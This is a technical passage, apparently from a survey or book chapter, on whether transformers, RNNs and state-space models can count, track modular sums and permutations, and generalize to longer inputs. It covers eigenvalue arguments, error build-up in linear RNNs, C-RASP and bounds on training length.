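Chang and Bisk also tested whether networks could count further than in training. A network can hardly be expected to output a number it never output in training, so each string began with a number to count from. After "60 a a a", for example, the right outputs for the a's are 61, 62 and 63. The training strings covered every number up to 100 but never had more than 50 a's in a row, while the test strings had up to 100 a's. In a second task, networks kept a separate count for each of ten symbols. No symbol occurred more than ten times, but the test strings were longer than the training strings.

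The table shows the accuracy of four-layer networks on positions beyond the training length. The first number in each pair is the best of five seeds and the second is the median.

| Network | Continuing from a given number | Counting ten symbols separately |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 46.1 / 39.2 | 100 / 100 |
| Transformer, sine waves | 48.6 / 36.7 | 100 / 99.8 |
| Transformer, learned position vectors | 51.9 / 26.6 | 100 / 99.9 |
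| Transformer, RoPE | 98.9 / 96.6 | 52.5 / 47.6 |
| Simple RNN | 100 / 100 | 85.3 / 81.9 |
| LSTM | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S4 (an early state-space model) | 100 / 100 | 72.9 / 67.2 |
| Mamba | 97.5 / 51.7 | 97.0 / 96.7 |

*All scores are percentages. Chang and Bisk took the best score reached at any point in training, so even the medians are somewhat optimistic.*

RoPE was the best encoding for transformers on the first task and the worst on the second. Chang and Bisk suggest that counting symbols separately requires attention to depend only on which symbol is present, while RoPE makes it also depend on distance. Their measurements support this, since attention scores varied more with position under RoPE than under the other encodings. Someone who tested only one task with one encoding could therefore conclude either that transformers can count or that they can't.

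RoPE's success on the first task depended on depth, since a one-layer transformer with RoPE reached only 37.7%. The four-layer version failed when the test strings were four times as long as the training strings.

The recurrent networks' perfect scores on the first task are weaker evidence of counting than they seem. A recurrent network can keep the current number in its state and move to the next number each time it reads an a. Training covered every such step up to 100, so the network only needs to act as a finite automaton with about 100 states. This explains how a tanh RNN could score 100% even though it cannot count without limit. A transformer has no state to carry forward, so the same test requires it to count more a's than it saw in training.

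## Modular sums and permutations, where small errors build up

A count can grow without limit, but a sum modulo $k$ has only $k$ possible values, and five objects have only 120 arrangements. A network that tracks such a state could therefore correct its stored values to the nearest valid state after every step, which would keep small errors from adding up. Nonlinear RNNs can learn to do this, but linear RNNs can't, even when they can represent the task exactly. How long a linear RNN stays accurate therefore depends on how small its errors are and how they combine.

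### Signs, rotations and reflections

The one-number solution to parity needs a multiplier of −1, so that $h_t = -h_{t-1}$ at each 1. Mamba can't use this solution because its multipliers lie between 0 and 1. On a string of ones, every step applies the same update, $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the state goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and approaches 10. After 200 steps it changes by less than a billionth per step, which is too small a change to represent in a 32-bit number near 10, so the network gives the same answer for 200 ones as for 201. With $a = 1$ the state would count the ones, but the output layer would have to tell odd counts from even ones, and the count would eventually become too large for its number format.

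In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extend this argument to matrices, with eigenvalues in place of the multiplier. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves. They prove that a linear RNN with finite precision can compute parity at every length only if some input gives one layer a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. (The StateBench network with non-negative multipliers avoids this requirement by relying on rounding within the recurrence.) They also trained diagonal linear RNNs on parity with strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256 bits. The networks scored perfectly with multipliers from −1 to 1 but performed at chance when the multipliers were restricted to between 0 and 1.

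Changing the sign of the state is not enough to track sums modulo 3, because adding 1 three times must return the state to where it started, and the only real number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself. Multiplying by the complex number $e^{2\pi i/3}$ works because it rotates the state by 120°. On the inputs 1, 2, 1, the state points to 120°, 0° and 120°, which stand for the sums 1, 0 and 1. Every modulus that is not a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in one matrix or in a product of several. Counting ones modulo 4 needs only sign changes and two layers. The first layer tracks parity, and the second changes sign whenever a 1 returns the parity to even.

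DeltaNet handles permutations with reflections. Its matrices have the form $I - \beta k k^\top$, where $k$ is a key vector of length 1. Each matrix multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The original design keeps $\beta$ below 1, so the matrix can only shrink that part. Grazzi and colleagues let $\beta$ rise to 2, where the matrix becomes a reflection. With $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, this reflection exchanges the first two entries of the state, as a permutation that swaps two objects would.

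Any rearrangement of $n$ objects takes at most $n - 1$ swaps, and each swap is a reflection, so a layer that applies $n - 1$ reflections per symbol can track any sequence of rearrangements. DeltaProduct, a later design, applies several updates of this kind per symbol. With enough layers, networks that use products of these update matrices can recognize any regular language.

Networks with complex multipliers track permutations of three objects differently. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) work through a two-layer version, with one layer for each stage of the TC0 circuit for this group. The first layer computes the parity of the swaps, and the second sums the rotations. One layer is not enough because its rotations give the same result in either order, while the result of combining permutations can depend on their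 order.

Having the right eigenvalues is not enough to solve permutation tasks. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) reports that one of its designs, H-LRU, could not solve them despite having negative and complex eigenvalues. Another design, which mixes the entries of the state within blocks, improved steadily as the blocks grew.

### What the complexity classes allow

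In 2024, Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba stay within TC0, like transformers. Their proof unrolls the recurrence into a sum:

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j.$$

Only the matrix products are difficult to compute. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so its products are powers of one matrix. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so its products split into products of ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both, but they cannot multiply long series of arbitrary matrices or compose long series of five-object permutations unless TC0 equals NC1. An earlier claim that models like S4 and Mamba can simulate any RNN assumed an unlimited number of layers.

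To remedy this, Merrill and colleagues give each input symbol its own full matrix, which for a permutation reorders the entries of the state. One layer of this network, IDS4, can recognize any regular language.

They then trained networks on the three groups of 60 elements and recorded how many layers each needed to exceed 90% accuracy on whole sequences. A simple RNN and IDS4 needed one layer at every length tested, for all three groups. On the two groups where order matters, $A_5$ and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two. The theory predicts this for $A_5$. The task on $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ is in TC0, so either these architectures cannot represent it with a fixed number of layers or training did not find the solution. The networks were trained and tested at the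 same lengths, so the experiment does not measure length generalization.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places all linear RNNs, whatever their matrices, in a class called PNC1. Its circuits have logarithmic depth and add, subtract and multiply whole numbers, then check whether the result is positive. PNC1 contains NC1, and therefore the composition of five-object permutations. DeltaNet and the related RWKV-7 can solve the hardest problems in PNC1, such as multiplying a long series of 3 × 3 matrices. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) weighs this gain against the poor recall of any fixed-size state.

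Nonlinear RNNs can do more than linear ones, provided that PNC1 is smaller than L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ for an input of length $n$. One problem in L is following a path through a graph where each node has at most one outgoing edge and the edges arrive in order. A nonlinear RNN stores the number of the current node and replaces it whenever the next edge in the input starts at that node. This requires comparing the state with the input, which a linear update cannot do.

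Merrill, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on graphs with up to 100 nodes. All the architectures did well at those sizes, but only the nonlinear RNN remained nearly perfect on graphs with up to 300 nodes. Every network used the same learning rate, so the failures are weaker evidence than the success. But the nonlinear RNN is harder to parallelize. For sequences of 64,000 to a million tokens, the researchers estimate that it needs 16 to 20 times as many parallel steps as a transformer, while a linear RNN needs about 3 times as many.

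A linear RNN with suitable matrices can track permutations, or products in any other finite group. If trained linear RNNs still fail where nonlinear ones succeed, a gap in capacity cannot be the whole reason.

### Why a linear update cannot correct its own errors

Chung and colleagues found another reason in what happens to small errors. Take a series of inputs that brings every state back to itself, such as two ones for parity or the same swap performed twice. Several linear updates in a row amount to a single one, $F(h) = Ah + b$. Suppose the network represents each state $g$ by a vector $c_g$ and the series returns each vector exactly, so that $F(c_g) = c_g$. Subtracting this equation for two states $g$ and $g'$ gives

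$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

The matrix therefore leaves every difference between two states unchanged. Now let the network's state be off by an error $\delta$ that points from one state towards another. Then

$$F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta,$$

and the error comes back at full size. A linear update that preserves every state exactly cannot shrink the errors that might turn one state into another. The theorem also covers networks in which several vectors stand for the same state, as long as the averages of those vectors differ from state to state.

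Letting the state decay does not help. If the multiplier for parity is −0.99 instead of −1, an error shrinks by 1% at each step, but so does the gap between "odd" and "even". After 500 ones, both have shrunk to 0.7% of their original size.

A nonlinear update can shrink the error while preserving the gap between states. Suppose a network replaces $h$ with $\tanh(2h)$ on a 0 and $\tanh(-2h)$ on a 1. Its two states settle near 0.957 and −0.957. If the state starts 0.1 too close to zero, the error falls to about 0.02 after one step and below 0.004 after two.

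### When the errors become too large

The learned update is never exactly right, so each pass through such a series adds a small error. Nothing in a linear RNN removes these errors, so they add up. If two states are 1 apart and each pass pushes the state 0.002 towards the wrong one, the state reaches the halfway point after 250 passes. If the errors were in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the state would typically take about 62,500 passes to get that far.

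Chung and colleagues measure this with the distinguishability ratio,

$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)}.$$

They run the network on many sequences and group its hidden states at step $t$ by the correct answer. $R(t)$ is the average distance of a hidden state from the centre of its group, and $M(t)$ is the smallest distance between two centres, both as the output layer sees them. While $q$ is below 1/2, a hidden state at the average distance is still closer to its own centre than to any other. If the drift per pass has a steady average $\bar\eta$, again as the output layer sees it, and $M$ stays constant, $q$ reaches 1/2 after about

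$$T_{\text{cross}} \approx \frac{M}{2\,\lVert \bar\eta \rVert}$$

passes. With the numbers above, that is $1/(2 \times 0.002) = 250$.

The drift cannot be read directly from a trained network, so the researchers ran their networks on long sequences and noted when $q$ passed 1/2. Across 107 runs on permutations of three objects, this point correlated strongly with the longest length the network could handle (0.87 on logarithmic scales). The method can help diagnose failures but not predict them, because it requires running the network at the lengths where it fails. The strong correlation is also unsurprising, since overlapping groups almost inevitably produce wrong answers. The threshold of 1/2 was too strict, since $q$ was typically about 0.97 at the longest length a network passed.

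To test the mechanism more directly, they added a little random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and compared the run with an undisturbed one. In the tanh RNN, the difference had shrunk to about 5 millionths of its original size by step 1,000. In Negative Mamba, a version of Mamba whose multipliers range from −1 to 1, about half of the difference remained at step 100, and the decay that removed the other half also acts on the states themselves.

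### How far the trained networks got

Chung and colleagues trained 13 architectures on parity ($C_2$), sums modulo 6 ($C_6$) and permutations of three objects ($S_3$), with an answer required after every symbol. Training began with sequences of length 2 and increased the length as accuracy improved, up to 60. Test sequences had 100 to 1,000 symbols. Each entry below gives the longest length at which the best of 81 runs had at least 90% accuracy, first with one layer and then with two.

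| Network | Update | $C_2$ | $C_6$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | multipliers from 0 to 1 | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | complex multipliers, size below 1 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one reflection-like update per symbol | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | two reflection-like updates per symbol | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
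| Token-gated RNN | full matrix, gates that depend only on the input | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

*A dash means that the network did not complete the training curriculum. An entry of 60 means that it did, but fell below 90% at length 100.*

With the best settings, the tanh RNN passed every test on all three random seeds. All the other networks in the table are linear in their state, and some of their results fit the eigenvalue theory well. Adding 1 modulo 6 and moving three objects round in a circle are both rotations, and each takes two reflections. With one layer, Gated DeltaProduct learned both tasks and Gated DeltaNet learned neither.

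Other results do not fit that pattern. Real multipliers cannot track sums modulo 6 at every length, but a one-layer Negative Mamba passed at length 100, well beyond the lengths it was trained on. Mamba-3 has the complex multipliers that modular sums require, but it got no further than length 100.

Several linear networks reached 1,000 on parity. Chung and colleagues explain that parity is a weak test of error correction. Each 1 reverses the sign of the accumulated error along with the state, so if every step adds an error of 0.002, the total on a string of ones alternates between 0.002 and 0 instead of growing. Parity also allows larger errors than tasks with more states. If $k$ states lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the network can tolerate an error of about $\sin(\pi/k)$, which is 1 for two states, 0.5 for six and 0.05 for sixty.

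The two-layer token-gated RNN is the hardest case to fit into a simple division between linear and nonlinear networks, because its update is linear in the state and yet it passed at length 1,000 on $S_3$. In the one-layer version, which passed at length 500, the injected noise had grown by a factor of about 400 billion by that length, but the distances between the states had grown too, so the network could still tell them apart. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that errors persist but not how soon they matter. The two-layer result was also unreliable. Over three seeds, the network's longest passing length averaged 467, with a standard deviation of 462.

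Nonlinearity alone is not enough either. On $S_3$, one-layer RNNs that replaced tanh with ReLU, a maximum, a minimum or a sorting of pairs all reached 1,000, but those that only normalized the whole state vector failed. Normalization rescales nearly all directions alike, so it can do little to shrink an error between two states while keeping the states apart.

Chung and colleagues also trained a causal transformer with RoPE. It learned parity and sums modulo 6 up to length 60 but failed at length 100. On $S_3$, it fitted its training sequences but did not generalize to new ones.

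### What "can track state" should mean

In exact arithmetic, a rotation by 120° tracks sums modulo 3 indefinitely. But a computer has to round the sine of 120°, which is 0.8660254…. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the nearest number is 0.8671875, which makes the rotation about 119.967°. On a string of ones, the state is 60° off after about 1,800 steps, halfway to the wrong answer, even if every other calculation is exact. With the sine stored in 32 bits, the error would take about 130 million steps to reach 60°.

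Random inputs would hide most of this drift, because a 2 rotates the state in the opposite direction from a 1 and their errors cancel. Chung and colleagues drew their inputs at random, as most testers do. Adding strings that repeat a single move would show whether a network's errors are all in the same direction.

A linear RNN built by hand from the values −1, 0 and 1 can track parity or the order of five objects over sequences of any length. Every number format stores these values exactly, so the network makes no rounding errors and needs no way to correct them. Training tends to end near such values rather than on them, so proving that the exact network exists does not show how long a sequence a trained one can handle.

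For a trained network, "can track state" is therefore best read as a claim about sequences up to a stated length. The claim should give the training length, the longest length passed, the accuracy needed to pass and the share of seeds that passed at that length. For example, the tanh RNN on $S_3$ was trained on lengths up to 60 and was at least 90% correct at length 1,000 in all three seeds. The same is not true of the two-layer token-gated RNN, although it has the same entry in the table.

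### Longer horizons claimed in 2026

Several new linear designs aim to track state over longer sequences. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives its network separate controls for erasing and writing. After training at length 128, the network was 21.8 percentage points more accurate than KDA, a similar model, on $S_3$ at length 512. Its lead was only 1.3 points on $S_5$, where every model in the comparison had low accuracy. In Chung and colleagues' tests, it reached the same lengths as the original Gated DeltaNet.

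Hartl and colleagues trained at lengths up to 128 and tested at lengths up to 1,024. Their KronLSTM did about as well as Gated DeltaNet on parity and $S_3$, and both beat Mamba-3 on those tasks. Mamba-3 did best on modular arithmetic.

Li and Lu (2026) use the strongest language, writing in *State Propagation Also Satisfies* that the signal in their complex-valued network survives with "absolute zero informational attenuation". Their evidence is that the network, trained at length 16, reached nearly 100% accuracy on a modulo-3 task at length 64. But in their own comparison, they place it among the networks whose accuracy decays with length, behind a plain RNN that generalized perfectly.

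Other researchers repeat a transformer's layers so that the number of computing steps grows with the input. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained such networks on 2 to 10 swaps of five objects, repeating the layers once per swap and using only the final arrangement as a target. Their larger network got 99.4% of arrangements right after 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% after 20 to 40, and was close to guessing after 40 to 80. An ordinary 12-layer transformer scored 38.1% on 11 to 19 swaps and 0% on 20 to 40. The input format mattered even more. A smaller network with repeated layers scored 90.6% on 11 to 19 swaps when each swap was a single token. When each swap was a short sentence, it scored 0% without position encodings and 0.3% with them.

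Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, repeated the middle layers of a small pretrained language model, trained the $k$-th repetition to give the arrangement after $k$ moves, and rescaled the state to a fixed size at each repetition. After training on at most 32 moves, the model got 95.5% of final arrangements right at 512 moves, compared with 55.7% for Zhang and colleagues' looped transformer, which had no pretraining. The 95.5% is a mean over six seeds with a standard deviation of 11 points, which would fit five runs near 100% and one near 73%.

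In a related test with one object to locate, the full method still worked at 16 times the training length, the longest tested. Without the rescaling, it failed before reaching 2.2 times the training length. When trained only on final answers, it reached at most 8 times. Normalization had failed as a substitute for tanh in Chung and colleagues' RNN, but here the repeated layers are already nonlinear, and the rescaling only keeps the size of the state from drifting.

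In all these tests, the network sees exactly which move took place. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tasks into traces of running code that occasionally print part of the state. Linear RNNs with suitable matrices did very well, and transformers failed. In code, however, a network cannot always see which action took place and may have to infer it from a later printout, in which case linear RNNs can do worse than nonlinear ones.

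## What success on longer inputs does and does not show

A network that has memorized its training data fails on new strings, even ones of familiar lengths. One that has learned a rule that holds only up to a certain length passes that test but fails on longer strings. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer without position encodings gives an answer for strings of every length. If its weights carry out the right algorithm on short strings, they may well do so on long ones.

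Their simplest example is counting from one number to another, so the correct response to the prompt "2 5" is 2, 3, 4, 5. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the transformers did not generalize to other lengths at all.

### Longer strings are not always harder

Longer strings test whether a network has learned a rule only if they require more of the skill in question, and random strings may not. For example, when two numbers are added, whether a column receives a carry depends on the nearest column to its right whose two digits do not sum to 9. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a network that used only the three columns to the right of each column would have enough information for about 95% of random 50-digit sums.

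Zhou and colleagues tested transformers on addition, with a marker at each digit to show its place. Models that wrote the answer in the usual order generalized to longer random sums, but not to sums with the longest possible chain of carries. They also generalized to these sums when the training data contained carry chains of every length in equal proportions.

### What failure on longer strings means

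Infinitely many rules are consistent with any finite training set, so a network that fits its training strings but fails on longer ones may have learned a different rule from the intended one. In that case, the failure reflects the network's inductive bias, and the architecture may still be able to compute the intended rule.

A network that fails on longer inputs may also have learned roughly the right rule but be unable to apply it at those lengths. In recurrent networks, small errors build up along the string. In transformers, the usually suspected causes are position encodings and attention.

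If no training string reaches position 80, a learned vector for that position keeps its random starting values. A fixed formula such as sine waves supplies a vector, but the rest of the network was never trained with it. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) avoids this by drawing each training string's position numbers at random from a much larger range and assigning them in increasing order. In a task that required finding a hidden symbol in a duplicated string, a network trained this way on strings of at most 40 symbols did well on lengths from 41 to 500. It reached that performance sooner than a network with ordinary relative encodings that trained on strings of up to 500 symbols.

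A transformer's accuracy on longer inputs can depend on how it encodes position, so testing only one encoding can underrate the architecture. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) compared a sine-wave encoding with one that grows linearly with position. The task was to track a walk along a short line with walls at both ends. The two versions had similar accuracy at length 40, but the sine-wave version was much worse at length 80.

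The best choice of positional encoding depends on the task. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compared four encodings with no encoding on reasoning and mathematical tasks, and using none worked best. But in Chang and Bisk's test of counting on from a given number, RoPE did far better than no encoding.

Attention also spreads out as strings grow, so a head with a fixed score advantage for one position gradually loses its focus, as in the First task. Multiplying all scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the length, would prevent this. With a score advantage of 2 before the multiplication, the right position's share is

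$$\frac{n^2}{n^2 + n - 1},$$

which rises from 98% at 50 symbols to 99.8% at 500. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume this scaling in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, but ordinary transformers do not have it.

### A programming language for predicting success

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will generalize on. They restricted RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, to a version they considered learnable, called RASP-L. RASP-L programs have no loops, and each line needs at most one transformer layer. A program can compare positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do arithmetic on positions, such as calculating the middle of a string.

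"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold: a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program solves it, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

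The experiments matched the conjecture. Transformers generalized on four tasks with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols. They did not generalize on parity, ordinary addition, or copying strings with repeated symbols. On parity, their accuracy was at chance for strings only five symbols longer than those in training.

The researchers also used the conjecture to change the parity task so that networks could generalize to longer strings, which is better evidence for the conjecture than a list of results that match it. They gave each bit a position marker and had the network write the running parity at each 1, so that a short program could solve the task. Most runs were then perfect on 50-bit strings once training included strings longer than 35 bits.

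*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task easy to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically, at least until training finds one worth strengthening. A more practical weakness of RASP-L is that nobody has defined it completely, so a program for a task may exist even if a tester doesn't find one.

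### Majority has a C-RASP program and parity does not

Huang and colleagues use C-RASP instead, where it is possible to prove that no program exists. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a count or a yes-or-no value at every position $i$. The following program solves majority:

1. $A(i)$ = the number of ones from position 1 to $i$
2. $B(i)$ = the number of zeros from position 1 to $i$
3. $M(i)$ = "yes" if $A(i) > B(i)$, otherwise "no"

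The value of the last line at the last position is the answer. On 01011, the program computes:

| | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $B$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $M$ | no | no | no | no | yes |

Huang and colleagues add periodic position tests, such as whether $i$ is even, and local ones, which can refer to a position a fixed number of places back.

Even with these additions, no program computes parity. The argument first covers a program without position tests, running on a string of ones. Its simplest conditions have the same value at every position, so a count of such a condition either stays at zero or rises by one with each symbol. Each sum of these counts follows a straight line, and two different lines cross at most once, so the result of comparing two sums stops changing beyond some length. The same reasoning then applies to conditions built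 from these comparisons, and so on through the program's last line. The program's answer therefore stops changing once the string is long enough, so it cannot match parity, which changes with each added one.

Position tests would help on a string of only ones, because the program could check whether the length is even, so the proof uses strings in which the ones are spaced out. If a program can test for even positions and look one place back, neither test distinguishes one 1 from another in the string 0010 0010 0010, since every 1 is at an odd position and follows a 0. Wider spacing has the same effect on any other program.

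Transformers can compute more than C-RASP describes, since hand-built transformers solve parity, which C-RASP cannot express. C-RASP is meant to describe the solutions transformers learn that also work on longer inputs.

### What Huang and colleagues proved and tested

Their theorem concerns an idealized learner that, for each $n$, receives the right answers for *all* strings of up to $n/2$ symbols. Among the transformers that accept up to $n$ symbols and fit these answers exactly, it picks one that nearly minimizes a penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends on position alone.

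If a task has a C-RASP program, then beyond some value of $n$ every transformer this learner picks gives the correct output on all strings of up to $n$ symbols. This is because one simple solution works at every length, which keeps the penalty of the chosen transformers below a fixed limit. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below that limit. Each wrong one fails on some finite string, which the training data eventually includes.

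Ordinary training instead takes gradient steps on a sample of strings, without this penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights have a similar effect on distant attention. The theorem also does not give the length at which success begins, or show that models must fail on every task without a C-RASP program.

C-RASP predicted very well whether trained transformers would generalize to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and counted a string as correct only if every output was right. On lengths from 101 to 150, the results matched the predictions for eight algorithmic tasks. Of 17 regular languages, transformers generalized on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably have none. One of those four requires only checking whether the latest symbol other than e was a b, which a two-state automaton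 can do. Circuit classes could not have predicted which tasks transformers would fail on, because all these tasks are in TC0.

The successes are a little less impressive because the researchers searched for training settings until a network did well on lengths up to 100. They therefore chose the network partly by its performance on strings twice as long as the training strings, much as one would with the longer of Butoi and colleagues' two validation sets.

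### How long the training strings must be

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that, for C-RASP in general, one cannot calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs that nest counts only two deep.

The proof turns equations into C-RASP programs. Take the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

which has two x's, three y's and six z's, and so represents 2 × 3 = 6. A program can check this pattern by comparing counts, for example by requiring at every y that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. By joining such pieces, one can write a program that accepts some string if and only if a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, as Yuri Matiyasevich showed in solving Hilbert's tenth problem. A formula for a sufficient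 training length would provide such an algorithm, because one could try all strings up to that length and see whether the program accepts any.

For each program size, some finite length is enough, but no computable function gives a sufficient length for every size. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives bounds for certain one- and two-layer transformers. Yang and colleagues explain that these bounds do not contradict their result, because those transformers have smoother feedforward layers than C-RASP programs appear to need.

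A sufficient length can be bounded for transformers that round to a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention. These transformers match the fragment C-RASP+, which can check whether a count has reached a threshold but cannot subtract one count from another. Yang and colleagues prove that a length exponential in program size is sufficient, and that no shorter length is sufficient in the worst case. The condition "exactly 1,000,000 a's" shows why. The number takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the shortest string that meets the condition has a million symbols. Majority falls outside this fragment because it compares two counts that can both grow without limit.

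### How many strings, and how long

Training on *all* strings up to an exponential length would require a doubly exponential number of strings. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a single exponential. They prove that if two C-RASP+ programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description, such as "a, repeated 1,000,000 times". Training on strings with short descriptions is therefore enough, and there are far fewer of them. The result also covers C-RASP programs without nested counts, which include majority.

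In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied how the number of training strings trades off against their length. Their proof covers fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Such a transformer passes through a limited series of stages as it reads a string and never returns to an earlier one. The same is true of a pair of transformers, so if two transformers agree on all strings long enough to take them through every stage, they agree on all strings.

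One of their test tasks is to say whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred. The stages are the sets of letters seen so far. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, but a random string of 50 letters does so about 60% of the time. Once most strings pass through all the stages, making them longer adds little, and adding more strings helps more.

Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained in the ordinary way and tested at five times the training length. For a given number of training symbols, training on a few long strings could work better than training on many short ones. The researchers discarded any run that did not fit all the training strings. The constants in their formulas are too large to give usable numbers for an actual network.

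### Why training often succeeds so much sooner

These bounds seem hard to reconcile with how transformers perform. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to find the most frequent symbol in strings of at most 10 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 52. Median accuracy on strings of length 60 was already 50%.

Part of the answer must be that the worst cases are unusual. A program that encodes an unsolved equation is very different from the three-line program for majority. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for programs without nested counts, a sufficient length grows only with the square of the program's largest constant.

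The theorems also require a network to be right on every string, however long, while a typical test stops at a few hundred symbols. Yang and colleagues note that accuracy always falls eventually as strings get longer. They attribute this to learning, since the networks are large enough to express the solution. That explanation does not cover every case, because limited precision and attention spread thinly over more symbols can also break a solution that worked on shorter strings.

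Zetzsche and colleagues propose that the program's size matters, as well as its existence. They use a version of parity that accepts a string if its number of a's is even and at most $2k$. A C-RASP program can do this by listing the accepted counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), but its size must grow in proportion to $k$. A program that accepts strings with more than $k$ a's only has to include the digits of $k$. Zetzsche and colleagues' bound on the number of training strings is therefore exponential in $k$ for the first task but only polynomial for the second.

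When tested on inputs two to three times the maximum training length, a four-layer transformer trained on "more than $k$ a's" had an accuracy of at least 93.8% for every $k$ up to 64. When the same transformer was trained on bounded parity, its accuracy at those lengths fell from nearly perfect at $k = 2$ to 84.2% at $k = 8$ and 74.2% at $k = 64$.

This fits the proposal but does not confirm it. The bound is an upper limit on the number of strings needed, so bounded parity might need far fewer. From $k = 16$ on, the networks also failed to fit bounded parity perfectly at the *training* lengths, which is a different problem from generalizing. The long test strings hardly tested parity. By a calculation from the sampling recipe, a network that checked only whether each string had at most $2k$ a's would score about 97% at $k = 8$, well above the trained network.

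A last explanation is that training favours simple solutions. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that draws random weights until they fit the data. Many settings of a large transformer's weights implement the same small C-RASP program, so random draws find one relatively often. For a fixed program, the number of examples this learner needs grows with the transformer's layers times its width, whereas a standard argument gives layers times the square of the width. The result covers new strings from the same distribution, not longer ones. But Henry and colleagues, who build on it, found that the size of the trained network made little difference in their length tests, while the size of the smallest network that can do the task mattered a lot.

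### Choosing lengths and wording the claim

The training strings should cover every length from the shortest to the maximum. To set the maximum, it helps to list the rival rules a network might learn and work out how often the training strings distinguish them from the intended rule. Zetzsche and colleagues had to do something like this for $k = 64$, where they raised the maximum to 256 because a string of 50 symbols can never contain more than 64 a's. If few strings distinguish the rules, using longer strings may be more efficient than using more of them.

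Huang and colleagues set a good example for other studies by using three ranges of input length: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final score. Studies should report the middle range, because using it to choose a network provides more guidance than the training lengths suggest.

Shifting each training string by a random offset trains the later positions too. Placing *short* test strings at late positions is also useful. If the network fails on those, the position encoding is at fault, and the test can't yet show whether the network learned the rule. A tester should try at least two encodings, or one encoding and no encoding, before attributing a failure on longer inputs to the architecture.

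The final test should include several lengths, with strings chosen to be hard at each length. Even if a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 strings of one length, its true error rate on such strings could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

A reasonable claim would be that eight of ten networks trained on lengths 1 to 50, with settings chosen on lengths 51 to 100, got at least 99% of strings right at length 150. "The network learned the rule" is a much stronger claim. It becomes more believable if accuracy stays high at several times the training length, on hard strings and across seeds, and if the task has a short C-RASP program. If the networks fail, a similarly limited claim is that this architecture, with this encoding and these training lengths, did not generalize to the tested length.

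## Looking inside a network that gives right answers

Different computations can give the same answers on every string in a test, so perfect accuracy does not show which one a network has learned. A network can compute parity by flipping a stored bit at each 1, or by counting the 1s and looking up whether the total is odd. The second method works only for totals the network has learned to look up, so the two methods can disagree on strings unlike those in the test.

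### Simulating 100 steps in seven layers

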